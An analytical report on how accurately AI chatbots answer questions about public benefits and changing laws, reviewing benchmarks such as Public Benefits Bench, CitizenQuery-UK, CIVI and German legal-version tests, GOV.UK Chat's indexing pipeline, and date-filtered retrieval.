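Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) is the most informative test for separating the causes of error. It tests general-purpose models, not government chatbots, on 459 questions about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps Americans on low incomes buy food. The federal government pays for the benefits, but states or counties run the programme, so the rules vary by place, and the questions cover every state. Policy experts checked the list of points that a good answer to each question should contain, about seven on average. A model's score is the share of those points it makes, not the share of questions it answers correctly. The published scores come from a random subset of 230 questions.

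Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, ran twelve models under four conditions. Each model answered with or without web search, and either in a single reply or in a conversation in which it could ask the person for more information. Another model played the person. The averages were:

| | Single reply | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 28.2% | 52.7% |
| Web search | 32.7% | 58.4% |

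Conversation added 24.5 points, while web search added only 4.5. One of the questions is whether a one-time bonus affects eligibility in Indiana. The answer depends on how large the bonus is and how often the employer pays one, and the simulated person gives those details only later in the conversation. A model that can reply only once has to guess them or cover every case.

Search lowered the scores of two models. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 34.7% to 32.1% in single replies, and Grok 4.1 Fast also fell slightly. Kimi K2.6 searched the most. With both aids, it ran about 58 searches per question and scored 56.6%, below the average.

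The gain from conversation probably overstates how much the missing facts matter, because a longer exchange gives a model more chances to make the points on the list even if it learns nothing about the person. In the sample conversation that Vals AI published, about a food-assistance balance in Missouri, the simulated client asked several detailed follow-up questions. Real claimants may be less thorough. Still, the gap between 24.5 and 4.5 is wide enough that a stricter design would probably produce the same ordering.

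Scores have risen since that study, which Vals AI first published in June 2026. At that time, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 68.1% when it had both aids. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%. But newer models don't always do better. GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63%, almost ten points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so an agency can't assume that a newer model will improve its chatbot's answers about benefits.

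The scoring is also imperfect. Vals AI chose Claude Opus 4.7 as its LLM judge after comparing several candidates' grades with experts' grades on 124 points from one model's answers. The judge agreed with the experts on 80.6% of the points. It tended to be too strict, rejecting 15 points that the experts accepted and accepting only 7 that they rejected. The published scores may therefore be several percentage points too low, and a gap of two percentage points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

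*Public Benefits Bench* also has some direct evidence about a changed law. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, signed in July 2025, extended SNAP's work requirements and restricted which immigrants can receive benefits. Vals AI found that the models averaged only 51.7% on questions about citizenship and immigration status, but did relatively well on exceptions to the work requirements, which the same law had changed. Vals AI suggests that newer models had learned about the work requirements in training because people wrote a great deal about them, while the immigration changes drew less discussion.

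The explanation is plausible, and it fits the Nevada voting question, where models trained after a rule changed still gave the wrong deadline. If it is right, obscure changes are the risky ones, and the date of a change matters less than how much text about it was in a model's training data. But only six questions covered citizenship and immigration status, so one or two hard ones could account for the low average. Immigrant eligibility is also complicated enough to cause mistakes without any recent change. The 43 questions about income, which has always been central to SNAP, averaged only 54.8%. To isolate the effect of the new law, testers would have needed scores on the same subjects from before July 2025.

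### Memory and search

*CitizenQuery-UK* tests how well models answer questions about British rules from memory. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model write questions from them in the style of people asking for advice on online forums. This produced 22,066 questions with expected answers. They put 7,355 of these to seven models and a sample of 500 to four others, without giving any of them search or documents.

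Software split each answer into separate claims, and an LLM judge checked each claim against the expected answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's claims that the expected answer supports with the share of the expected facts that the model covers. Without worked examples to imitate, the models had average scores of 0.75 to 0.87 and median scores of 0.86 to 0.96. The high medians and lower averages mean that the typical answer was close to GOV.UK's but a minority were very bad. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, had a median of 0.96 and an average of 0.81.

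The models almost never abstained, which means declining to answer or giving a reply such as "I don't know." The highest abstention rate in that round was 1.4%, and one model answered every question. So the very bad answers came with no warning to distinguish them from the good ones.

These scores may be too high. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest average, made nearly 17 more claims per answer than the expected answers did, and the expected answers were only about 500 characters long. To give it an average of 0.87, the judge must usually have accepted more claims than there were facts to support them. Some claims may have been repeated, but the judge was a small model and may have accepted claims too readily.

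Majithia and colleagues also acknowledge that GOV.UK changes constantly, and that their fixed set of expected answers went out of date almost as soon as they released it. A model that answers with this year's rule will lose marks if the expected answer uses last year's, so the test could reward outdated answers. The team plans regular updates to prevent this.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models that could search, then traced why answers were wrong. Their test, CIVI, has 4,097 multiple-choice questions based on government web pages in Canada, the United States and Australia. Each question has eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model has to choose all the correct options and no others. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.3%. Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions, so a careful person could find most of the answers.

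For every wrong answer, the researchers gave the model the correct page and asked again. If it still failed, they attributed the error to poor comprehension, which accounted for less than 5% of each model's errors. Otherwise they checked the record of its searches. In 34.5% of the failures, on average, the model hadn't searched. In another 37.6%, it had searched without retrieving the right page. In most of the rest, it had retrieved the right page and still chosen a wrong answer, perhaps because other pages in the results gave a different rule.

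Some of those failures are presumably outdated answers, but the breakdown can't show how many. A wrong answer from memory may repeat a superseded rule, or the model may never have learned that city's rule. The wrong options don't distinguish these cases, because a language model wrote them by altering a threshold or deadline on the current page or by inventing a plausible misconception. If one of the wrong options had been last year's figure, the researchers could have counted how often models chose it.

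CIVI provides little evidence about missing facts, because the researchers wrote every question to be answerable from a single page. This makes marking fair, but the questions are unlike those that a pensioner or a SNAP applicant tends to ask.

### One model, three tests

The scores can't be ranked against one another, and the results for a single model show why. Claude Haiku 4.5 took all three of the independent benchmarks:

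| Test | Help available | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CitizenQuery-UK* | None | 0.87 out of 1 | 1st of 11 |
| CIVI | Web search | 45% | 10th of 10 |
| *Public Benefits Bench* | None | 15% | 12th of 12 |
| *Public Benefits Bench* | Web search and conversation | 54% | 9th of 12 |

Each test included a different set of other models, which affects the ranks, but the scores are far apart because the tests differ in their questions and grading. *CitizenQuery-UK* gives partial credit for each claim and takes its questions from a website famous for clear writing. In CIVI, a model that picks only two of the three correct options gets no credit. In *Public Benefits Bench*, a short and entirely true answer can score badly because it leaves out most of what the experts wanted.

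Similar scores can mean different things. The leading scores on *Public Benefits Bench* and CIVI are 77% and 78%, but the first means that answers left out or got wrong about a quarter of what a claimant should be told, while the second means that a model chose exactly the right options on most questions and failed the rest. GOV.UK Chat's 90% is for questions the public actually asked, answered by a system built to draw on one website. GDS says its chatbot does better on government questions than widely used consumer assistants. That is believable, but these benchmarks can't confirm it because none included GOV.UK Chat.

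### How much of the error comes from changed rules

For benefits questions, missing facts about the person probably cause more errors than changed rules do. The SNAP results are the best evidence for this, although the five-to-one ratio between the gains from conversation and from search is too crude to take literally. Some of the 4.5-point gain from search comes from supplying rules the model never learned, rather than rules that changed. But the gain doesn't include outdated answers that went uncorrected because the search found only an old page.

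Missing rules are a third cause, and they may matter as much as changed ones. Charlie had no information on business tax. In the SNAP test, models consistently struggled with local offices' procedures, such as how to reschedule a missed interview. Agencies often don't publish these procedures, which leaves chatbots with nothing to retrieve.

The *CitizenQuery-UK* scores also suggest that rule changes account for a minority of the problem. Models with no access to current pages should be especially vulnerable to rule changes, yet their typical answers closely matched GOV.UK's. Even if the judge scored them generously, most of GOV.UK's guidance must have stayed the same between the models' training and the day the researchers copied the pages.

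But average accuracy across all subjects is a poor guide to the danger just after a rule changes. Suppose 5% of the public's questions concern rules that changed in the past year. A chatbot could get all of those wrong and still score 90% overall, by getting just under 95% of the others right. Errors of this kind also affect many people at once, whereas a missing fact about rental income misleads only pensioners who have rental income. If GOV.UK Chat had still been using the old heating payment rule in November 2025, and one question in a hundred had been about that payment, its accuracy score would have fallen by at most one percentage point, but most of the pensioners who asked would have been wrongly told that they were getting nothing.

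## Keeping the chatbot's sources up to date

When a rule changes, an agency could train its chatbot's model further on the new text (fine-tuning) or replace the documents that the model answers from (retrieval). The British government uses retrieval for GOV.UK Chat. In its account of the chatbot, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explains that GOV.UK changes so often that retrieval gives more accurate answers than fine-tuning.

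Fine-tuning is also harder to check than an edit to a page. An official can read the edited page and see the new figure. After fine-tuning, she can only test the model with questions, and it may still give the old figure when someone words a question differently.

More training doesn't reliably displace an old rule anyway, as the Nevada voting question showed. There is similar evidence from India, which amended its law on enforcing contracts in 2018. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Meta AI and Perplexity's Sonar on 60 legal cases. The systems scored 80% to 100% on two sets of ten cases about long-settled doctrine, but only 50% to 70% on the ten about the amended law and related recent judgments. All three systems appeared years after the amendment. However, ten cases are very few, and the amended law may be harder.

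A model can also reproduce a rule's old text when the new text is in its prompt. *BLT* (2023), a test of how well models handle basic legal text, made a small but meaningful change to a subsection of the US Code, put the changed version in the prompt and asked the model to repeat it. In 1,000 attempts, Claude 2.1 returned the original wording 17 times. That model is obsolete, and its successors probably make the mistake less often. Even at 1.7%, the problem would be small compared with an outdated document, which can make nearly every answer about the rule wrong.

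### From an edit to an answer

GOV.UK Chat's developers have published their notes on how the system takes in a changed page, under the title *govuk-chat*.

When an editor publishes a corrected amount in the winter fuel guide, GOV.UK's publishing system puts a message containing the page into a queue, and GOV.UK Chat's indexing program collects it from there. Messages can arrive out of order, so the program ignores a message if the index already holds a newer version of the page at that web address. Without this check, an earlier edit that arrived late could overwrite the correction.

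Next the program checks that the page is in English, is a type the program can read, and has not been withdrawn. If the page fails any check, the program deletes everything in the index from the page's address.

If the page passes, the program splits it at its headings into passages and compares them with those already in the index. It sends only new or altered passages to Amazon's Titan model, which converts them to numbers for searching. Here, the program would replace the passage on amounts and leave the one on eligibility alone. The next person to ask how much the payment is should get an answer based on the corrected text.

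Updating single passages saves a lot of work because the index has about 700,000 passages, taken from about 100,000 of the more than 700,000 pages on GOV.UK. According to DSIT, the system leaves out documents that are likely to contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot. To rebuild the index from scratch, staff have to queue a message for every live document on the site, which the developers counted at close to a million in mid-2024. The developers warn that this takes a significant amount of time.

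The notes don't include how long an edit usually takes to reach the index. It probably takes minutes on an ordinary day and longer after a mass update, because each copy of the program handles one message at a time.

The most worrying weakness is the program's error handling. If the developers anticipated an error, the program returns the message to the queue and tries again. If the error is unexpected, the program discards the message, because the developers assume that somebody will have to fix the code first. The system reports the error to them, but the old passages stay in the index until someone resends the message or the editor republishes the page. One page could therefore stay out of date for months while the rest of the index is current. An average update time would not reveal this, but regularly comparing the dates of the indexed pages with those on the live site would.

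The page is also the only place to correct a wrong amount. The Government Digital Service has ruled out fixes for particular questions because the chatbot covers too many subjects for that approach to work. New York's staff, by contrast, seem to have fixed MyCity's answers one by one.

### Scheduled crawls and live searches

Many websites have no publishing system that can send an alert for each edit. The usual alternative is a crawl, in which a program visits a list of pages at fixed intervals and copies them into the index. With a weekly crawl, an edit takes up to seven days to reach the index, and three and a half on average.

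It isn't clear whether the Canadian tax chatbot works this way. *CRA's online chat services*, the Canada Revenue Agency's public introduction to the chatbot, names Canada.ca as the chatbot's source but gives no refresh schedule. A taxpayer who uses the chatbot just after a threshold changes can't tell how old its copy of the site might be.

The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a set of notes for a parliamentary hearing in October 2025, describes an expansion of that chatbot's collection from 6,000 web pages to over 18,000 by early November. The agency expected the extra pages to improve its answers for businesses and trusts as well as individuals, and business tax was the gap the Auditor General had found in Charlie. But the expansion also gives the agency three times as many pages to keep current. If one page in a hundred fell behind the law,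 the smaller collection would contain 60 outdated pages and the larger one 180.

Canada's other federal chatbot, AI Answers, searches government websites when a user asks a question, downloads the pages it needs and answers from them without keeping copies. The Canada.ca Experience Office chose this design because web content changes frequently. An edit to a page can affect the next answer, but each user has to wait for the search and the download.

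Live search still depends on finding the right page, and the search tool's own index may not yet list a page published an hour ago. On budget day in 2025, staff refined the web addresses for the chatbot themselves once the new pages were live.

### Calculating the update delay

The update delay has two parts:

update delay = lateness of the official page + lateness of the index

The page's delay is the time from the rule's effective date until an editor corrects the page, and the index's delay is the further time until the chatbot can retrieve the corrected text.

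Suppose 20 people a day ask about a rule, and every answer is wrong while the old text is in the index. If the official page is updated three days late and the index takes up to seven more days to pick up the change, the delay is up to ten days and up to 200 people get a wrong answer. Immediate indexing would cut the delay to three days and the number of people to 60. The table also gives the average for a weekly crawl and the results when the page is updated on time.

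| Wrong answers | Page three days late | Page on time |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly crawl, worst case | 200 | 140 |
| Weekly crawl, average | 130 | 70 |
| Immediate indexing | 60 | 0 |

On average, publishing the page on time helps nearly as much as replacing the weekly crawl. An agency that spends heavily on its index but leaves its editors short of time will fix only about half of the problem.

People ask most about a rule when it has just changed and is in the news, so a late page causes more wrong answers than the table suggests. If 100 people a day asked during the first three days, the late page alone would produce 300 wrong answers, even if the chatbot indexed the update immediately.

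### When the page changes too early

A page can also change before the rule does. The page's lateness is then negative, and a fast index makes matters worse.

Suppose the minimum wage rises on 1 April, and an editor replaces the old rate with the new one on 20 March without putting a date beside it. A chatbot that indexes edits immediately would give employers April's rate for the last 12 days of March. At 20 questions a day about what to pay now, that makes 240 wrong answers. A weekly crawl might not pick up the edit until 27 March, which would cut the number to 100.

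Publishing a rule early sometimes helps. A pensioner who asked in June 2025 about the coming winter needed the new winter fuel rule, which GOV.UK had already published even though the amounts were not yet settled.

GOV.UK has been trying out a tool that could prevent the minimum wage error. According to dxw's *Improving GOV.UK Publishing* (2026), a contractor's account of the work, editors can store a fact once and use it on any number of pages. When someone changes the fact, the system updates and republishes every page that uses it, immediately or on a scheduled date. In a trial with basic State Pension data, updating four pages took 7 minutes instead of about 40. Each republished page should also send a message to GOV.UK Chat, so the chatbot would get the new figure from all four pages on the right day.

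But an employer who asks in March about April's wages would then get the old rate. A page that gives both rates, each with its dates, can serve both employers if the chatbot picks the right rate for the date each one is asking about.

### What a fast index can't fix

Official texts can lag the law by much more than three days. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) describes a German act on data protection in telecommunications that took effect on 14 May 2024. By 30 July 2025, more than 14 months later, the government's free website of federal law still had not included it in the current text. A chatbot relying on that website would have repeated the old law throughout, however often it checked for updates.

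Judges make this kind of mistake too. In October 2019, a higher administrative court prohibited evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium because of noise limits that had been out of date for two years. The newer limits allowed five more decibels.

*Manage existing GOV.UK content*, the guidance for GOV.UK's publishers, explains how to find pages that are overdue for review. But the search relies on a review date that someone chose when they last updated the page. If Parliament changes a threshold before that date, the page won't count as overdue.

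Checking a chatbot's answers can help departments find problems in its sources. All four departments that took part in the third trial of Canada's AI Answers found problems in their own web content while grading its answers. One team noticed that the chatbot's confusing replies came from unclear pages.

An index that updates quickly also picks up contradictions between sources. HMRC's policy paper and GOV.UK's current guidance give different months for the start of the double winter fuel deductions, and GOV.UK Chat could index both within minutes of publication. Storing each shared fact in one place would keep current guidance pages consistent, but it wouldn't resolve this contradiction. A policy paper records what the government planned at the time, so officials have little reason to rewrite or withdraw it.

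GOV.UK Chat removes pages that officials withdraw, as long as it receives the withdrawal message. An index built by a crawler may keep them if the crawler adds and updates pages without checking for removed ones. The old text then stays searchable after the public page has disappeared, and a user who follows the link to check the answer finds no page.

A chatbot may also use outdated text that was never on a public page. According to DSIT, GOV.UK Chat's output draws on "previous question and answer examples" as well as GOV.UK content. DSIT doesn't describe the examples, and they are harmless if they only show the model what a good answer looks like. But if one contains a benefit amount, the model could copy it after the amount has changed. Editing GOV.UK wouldn't correct that, so staff would have to review the examples whenever a rule changed.

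An index of public documents lacks anything agencies haven't published, such as a local office's procedure for a missed interview. Vals AI recommends building benefits chatbots on internal sources too, including process manuals, notices of policy changes and caseworker training material. This would fill gaps, but internal documents also go out of date, and the public can't report errors in documents they haven't seen.

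### Asking a model for the current law

Legislatures often publish an amendment as a set of instructions, such as "replace 3,000 with 5,000". Someone has to apply the instructions to the old text to produce the current one, which lawyers call consolidation. If a language model could do this reliably, the official text could be ready on the day an amendment took effect.

Prior and colleagues tested this on 908 amended provisions from four German codes, covering civil, criminal, commercial and income tax law. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the old text and the amendment, and compared its version with the official one. The two matched exactly in 50.3% of cases. The researchers also tested 117 chains of amendments, averaging 2.8 each, in which the model had to apply each amendment to the result of the previous one. Its version matched the official one in only 20.5% of these chains.

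Compounding alone explains most of the drop. If each step had an independent 50% chance of success, about 15% of the chains would have come out right. Mistakes early in a chain can also cause others, because a later amendment may refer to words that an earlier one should have inserted.

An exact match is a strict test, since a misplaced comma counts as a failure. A legal expert therefore examined 100 of the texts that didn't match. In 27, the differences were cosmetic or barely affected the meaning. In 48, they materially changed the law, for instance by altering a threshold or an exception. If those 100 are typical, the model got the substance of the law wrong for about a quarter of single amendments. Automated similarity scores would not have revealed these errors. They averaged 93% to 99%, because a text with "may" in place of "must" is nearly identical to the correct one.

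The results depend as much on the source documents as on the model. The researchers had to extract the amendments from PDFs with several columns of text. They blame extraction errors for much of the poor result on income tax, where only 30% of single amendments and 2% of chains matched. They contrast this with a Japanese system from 2008, which worked from well-structured text and reached 99.47% accuracy with sixteen search patterns and no language model. The researchers also used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and today's best models would surely do better. Even so, governments that want faster consolidation might gain more by publishing amendments in a structured format than by buying a better model.

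Backdated laws are a separate difficulty. The researchers left out five official documents with backdated amendments because the German website doesn't show them, so there was nothing to check the model's text against. The UK's winter fuel charge, which took effect 11 months before it became law, would have posed the same problem.

Prior and colleagues conclude that people should treat a model's consolidated text as a draft and check it carefully. This check adds some delay between an amendment and the update to the index.

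### Curated sources or the open web

An agency could avoid maintaining an index by letting its chatbot search the whole web. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches before the relaunch of Evrópuvefur, a service at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union. The service is government-funded but editorially independent. Iceland was then preparing for an August 2026 referendum on whether to resume EU membership talks.

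The researchers had a language model write 287 questions covering the public debate. Google's Gemini models answered each question twice, once using about 670 articles that experts had written for the service and once using the open web. Five social science students with a background in EU affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

| | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
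| Factually accurate, among those that answered | 89% | 85% |
| Cited at least one source that a reviewer flagged | 6% | 35% |

The model answered far more of the questions using web search than using the articles. The articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and nobody had updated them, so they had little on the current debate. In 87% of the cases where the model failed to answer from the articles, its response was that they didn't contain enough information. When both methods produced an answer, the difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

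The flag rates aren't a fair comparison, because reviewers could flag curated articles only as outdated and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The study is good evidence that open search brings in weak sources, such as opinion pieces and partisan sites. But because it didn't count outdated web pages, it can't show which method leads a chatbot to repeat more outdated rules.

A 6% rate of outdated sources looks low for 13-year-old articles, probably because the debate had moved on to questions the articles didn't cover and the model abstained. A benefits index last updated in 2013 would do much worse, because it would have an amount for most benefits and nearly all of those amounts would be wrong.

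The gap in coverage would also be smaller for an agency that maintains its site. According to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, the chatbot doesn't search external sites. It seldom needs to for questions about British rules, because most of the guidance is on GOV.UK. Deciding whether to allow external searches is harder for a small agency with a few hundred neglected pages.

A compromise would be to let the model search the web but tell it which sites to prefer. When Einarsson and colleagues added a list of trusted sites to the model's instructions, the share of citations to those sites rose from 12% to just 21%. An agency that wants answers only from official pages has to restrict the search itself.

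### Publishing for outside chatbots

People who use general assistants and search engines instead of an official chatbot may not read the official page, even if it is good. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), a World Bank study of how well AI systems can use government websites, cites research on Americans' web searches. People clicked through to a website 8% of the time when the results included an AI summary, compared with 15% when they did not. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits.

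Agencies can make the current rule easy for software to find and read. Jordan and colleagues advise them to keep official pages current and open to search programs, use consistent terms, and state exactly where and to whom each rule applies. This advice is sensible, but their test of chatbots in 166 countries doesn't show that following it makes answers more up to date, because the test scored whether answers had official sources, not whether they were correct.

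*AI Is the New Front Door to Government. The Bots Need Help*, an opinion article in *Governing*, suggests that agencies put eligibility rules and deadlines on stable web pages as well as in PDFs and interactive calculators, because AI tools often can't read those two formats. It also recommends adding a "last updated" line and a note on what has changed. Marin County in California is starting to assess how often AI tools cite its pages and how often they cite other sites, which would give it a baseline for judging whether such changes help.

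A page's "last updated" date is of limited use for telling when a rule applies, because it can change when an editor fixes a spelling mistake. A machine-readable effective date would be more useful. This is a label in the page's code that gives the day a rule takes effect and, once known, the day it ends.

The UK's official legislation website already attaches dated notes to amendments. *VersionRAG* (2025), a study of retrieval from documents with several versions, examined 259 pairs of successive versions of laws from the site. In 62% of the pairs, the text added to the newer version included a note of an amendment with the same date as that version. Without such notes, two versions can be almost impossible to tell apart. One law in the study was about 105 kilobytes long, but only one paragraph of its enacted text changed between 2012 and 2022.

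Some agencies also publish llms.txt, a short text file that lists the pages language models should treat as authoritative. Maryland is one of only two US states and territories with one, according to Vals AI. It uses the file to instruct models not to paraphrase emergency alerts and to send people to the official channels instead.

There is little evidence that these files work. In the Icelandic test, the list of trusted sites was part of the model's instructions and still had only a modest effect. A file on a government website probably has less effect, because the company that runs the chatbot decides whether its system reads the file. The file must also be kept up to date like any other official page. If it still names last year's guidance as authoritative, it will direct models to a superseded rule.

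## Finding the version of the rule that applies

Replacing an old passage in the index with the corrected one helps people who ask about the current rule, but it can remove the only text that would correctly answer a question about last year's rule.

A chatbot can therefore choose the wrong version in two ways. It can apply a superseded rule to events that happened after the amendment, as MyCity very probably did with the $15 minimum wage, or it can apply today's rule to events that an earlier version governs. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004. Under the Inheritance Law of the time, a recorded will could not override a notarised one. The Civil Code of 2021 changed the priority of notarised wills, and the AI systems that applied it to this dispute reached the opposite of the correct conclusion.

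People often ask public services about the past. They fill in a tax return after the tax year ends. Someone who gets a letter about an old overpayment needs to know what she was entitled to when the agency paid her, and a claimant with a pending appeal needs the rule that governed the original claim.

Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the facts occurred, so a chatbot with only the current text can't reliably answer questions about past events, however good its model is. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of legal question answering in Thailand, points out that a collection of current law doesn't contain the earlier law if it has since been repealed.

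### What models remember about old versions

Training data usually includes several versions of a law, so a model might recall the right one without any documents. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this on Chinese law in *LexKairos*. In one task, they gave eight models the name of a statute and a date and asked which version was in force. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash in reasoning mode, was right on 60.6% of 452 questions. Reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering, made little difference. GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% with it and 60.0% without it.

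In reasoning mode, both models correctly calculated the number of days between two events in a court case about 98% of the time, so arithmetic wasn't the difficulty. Many of the wrong answers about versions named the right statute but omitted or misstated the version label, so strict marking may account for some of them. Even so, an agency couldn't rely on a model's memory to choose between last year's rule and this year's.

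Fan and colleagues asked models to recite articles of Chinese law as they stood at various times between 2000 and 2025. The models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, and worse on both older and newer ones, so a chatbot that relies on memory can misstate earlier rules as well as recent ones.

Models may have favoured the older rule on the Nevada voting question, but they sometimes favour the newer one. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) cites a test on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from around the time of the new Civil Code, in which nine models strongly favoured the newer law. A typical mistake, according to *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), is to apply the Code's contract provisions to a case that the earlier Contract Law governs.

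### The German statute study

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests for both errors with 312 questions on six German federal statutes, including the civil code, the income tax act and the building code. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 questions with answers, and two senior law students and a lawyer rejected more than half of them. They rejected some because the amendment had only changed the wording, and others because both versions of the law led to the same result.

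In 115 of the questions, the events happened after an amendment too recent to be in the models' training data. In one, a landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant objects by email on 20 February, and the landlord replies that the objection is invalid without a handwritten signature. That was the rule in 2024, but since 1 January 2025 the civil code has required only "text form", which includes email, so the objection is valid.

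Another 113 questions need an older version of a single provision. In one, a police officer ordered a blood sample in March 2017 from a driver who seemed drunk, without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful because police could not order such samples themselves until 24 August 2017.

The remaining 84 questions require several provisions, including at least one in an older version. In one question, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020, and the company loses €1.2 million. The company can recover only €1 million, which was the limit on the auditor's liability at the time. Under the current limit of €1.5 million, it could recover the whole loss.

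The researchers tested ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the questions about recent amendments, since these models' training data ended before the amendments. They tested ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 on the questions about older law. Each model answered in four settings: from memory, with web search, and with two kinds of retrieval from a database of dated provisions. Both kinds of retrieval first removed every version not in force on the date in the question. One then picked the provisions closest in meaning to the question, while the other had the model choose them from the statute's table of contents.

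The table gives the share of answers whose legal conclusion was fully correct, according to an LLM judge whose grades agreed closely with a legal expert's.

| Questions | Model | Memory | Web search | Date filter, closest meaning | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendment | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| Recent amendment | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
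| Older law, one provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| Older law, one provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| Older law, one provision | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| Older law, several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43% | 39% | 57% | 62% |
| Older law, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 64% | 74% | 79% |
| Older law, several provisions | DeepSeek v3.2 | 27% | 30% | 39% | 45% |

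Retrieval with a date filter beat both memory and web search in every row. The memory scores also overstate what the models know, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer and guessing would get about half of those right. On the questions about recent amendments, neither model ever gave fully correct reasoning from memory, but with the date filter they did on 46% to 51% of questions.

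Refusals complicate the comparison. The researchers told the models to answer only from the legal texts provided and to refuse if these were insufficient, and seem to have kept this instruction in the memory setting, where there were no texts. In that setting, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 single-provision questions. If refusals earned no credit, it was right on 45% of the questions it answered, still far below its 79% to 81% with the date filter. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 questions about recent amendments and was right on only 30% of the rest. A model that consistently applied the old rule would also do worse than guessing, because the old rule gives the wrong answer to these questions.

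Giving ChatGPT-5.2 the provisions closest in meaning to each question helped more than its score shows. On the 84 questions involving several provisions, its score rose only from 43% from memory to 57% with those provisions. But it also refused 20 questions instead of 3, so its wrong or partly wrong answers fell from 45 to 16.

Web search did not reliably fix the problem. With it, the models scored 20 to 24 percentage points higher on events after October 2014 than on earlier ones, probably because search engines rank current pages higher. The other settings showed no significant gap like this, so the study is only weak evidence that the models themselves are biased towards newer law.

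Retrieval gave the models a clean database of statutes as well as a date filter, so the comparison with web search doesn't show the effect of the filter alone. Prior and colleagues therefore removed the filter for a subset of the questions, and accuracy dropped substantially.

### How a date filter works

The German system follows these steps:

1. Find the date of the facts, *d*, in the question. A simple text pattern that recognises dates does this.
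2. Ask the model which statute the question concerns.
3. Keep only the versions of that statute's provisions for which start date ≤ *d* < end date. A version without an end date is still in force.
4. Retrieve the relevant provisions from those that remain, for example by finding the six passages closest in meaning to the question and taking the full provision around each.
5. Give these provisions to the model and have it answer.

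For the tenant's email, *d* is 20 February 2025. The version that required a signature ended on 1 January 2025, so step 3 discards it and the model never receives it.

The end date has to be the first day the old version no longer applies. If both the old and new versions include the day of the change, the filter keeps both. The Department for Work and Pensions' notes on its winter fuel guidance would cause this problem because their dates overlap.

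The filter has to come before the search by meaning, because that search can hardly tell two versions of a rule apart. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) explains that successive versions of a tax provision often differ by a single rate or threshold, so software converts them into nearly identical lists of numbers.

One study tested date filtering on French tax law with eleven models and 209 questions. France's official legal database lists each version of a provision with its start and end dates, and the researchers collected 32,436 versions, including some that take effect as late as 2031. On average, the models answered 3.0% of the questions correctly from memory, 2.7% when given the current text of the right provision, and 98.3% with a system that had to find the provision and select the version that applied on the date in question.

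The two low scores were almost guaranteed, because the test included only questions that none of the models had answered correctly from memory in four attempts, and the current text contained the answer to only one of them. The 98.3% is more informative, but a public chatbot probably wouldn't match it. About 84% of the questions included the provision number, which a taxpayer is unlikely to know, and the answer was always a figure in the text. The German questions required a model to find the provision and apply it to a story, which is probably why no score on them exceeded 87%.

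At least one system of this kind is in regular use. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese product for staff at public-service counters and on hotlines. The product filters about 73,000 documents by version, place and type of applicant before the model answers. It scored 97.7 on 200 questions, compared with 88.1 for Gemini File Search, a Google service that answers from whatever documents a customer uploads. The product's developers ran the comparison. The two systems also used different models and indexes, so the filters may explain only part of the gap.

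If the software misreads the effective date of the right document, a strict filter removes that document entirely, while a ranking would only move it down the list. The Chinese system therefore excludes a document only when its confidence in the date is high, and it relaxes its filters one at a time if too few documents remain. If the evidence is still insufficient, it gives no answer and lists the missing information.

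### Where date filters fail

The most common problem is likely to be a question without a date. Every question in the German and French tests included a date, but a pensioner might ask, "Do I have to pay back what I got last winter?", where a pattern that looks for dates would find nothing. The chatbot could infer the date from the wording, ask for it, or assume that the question is about today. Assuming today works for "What is the minimum wage?" but not for "Was my employer allowed to pay me that?"

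AI systems that search the web often leave the date out of their searches even when they have it. Fan and colleagues tested systems on two sets of questions, of 896 and 768, and about two-thirds of the questions named a year. Existing systems included a date in only 97 to 227 searches per set. After the researchers trained a small model on dated legal questions, rewarding it for correct answers, it included a date in 502 searches on one set and 537 on the other. Some of the increase may come from searching more often, since these figures are counts rather than rates.

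A question can also contain several dates. Suppose the landlord had given notice on 20 December 2024 and the tenant had objected by email on 10 January 2025. The German study's model answer applies the version in force when the tenant objected, so the email would be valid. A system that used the first date in the question would retrieve the signature rule and get the answer wrong. Which date counts is a legal question that has to be answered before a filter is applied.

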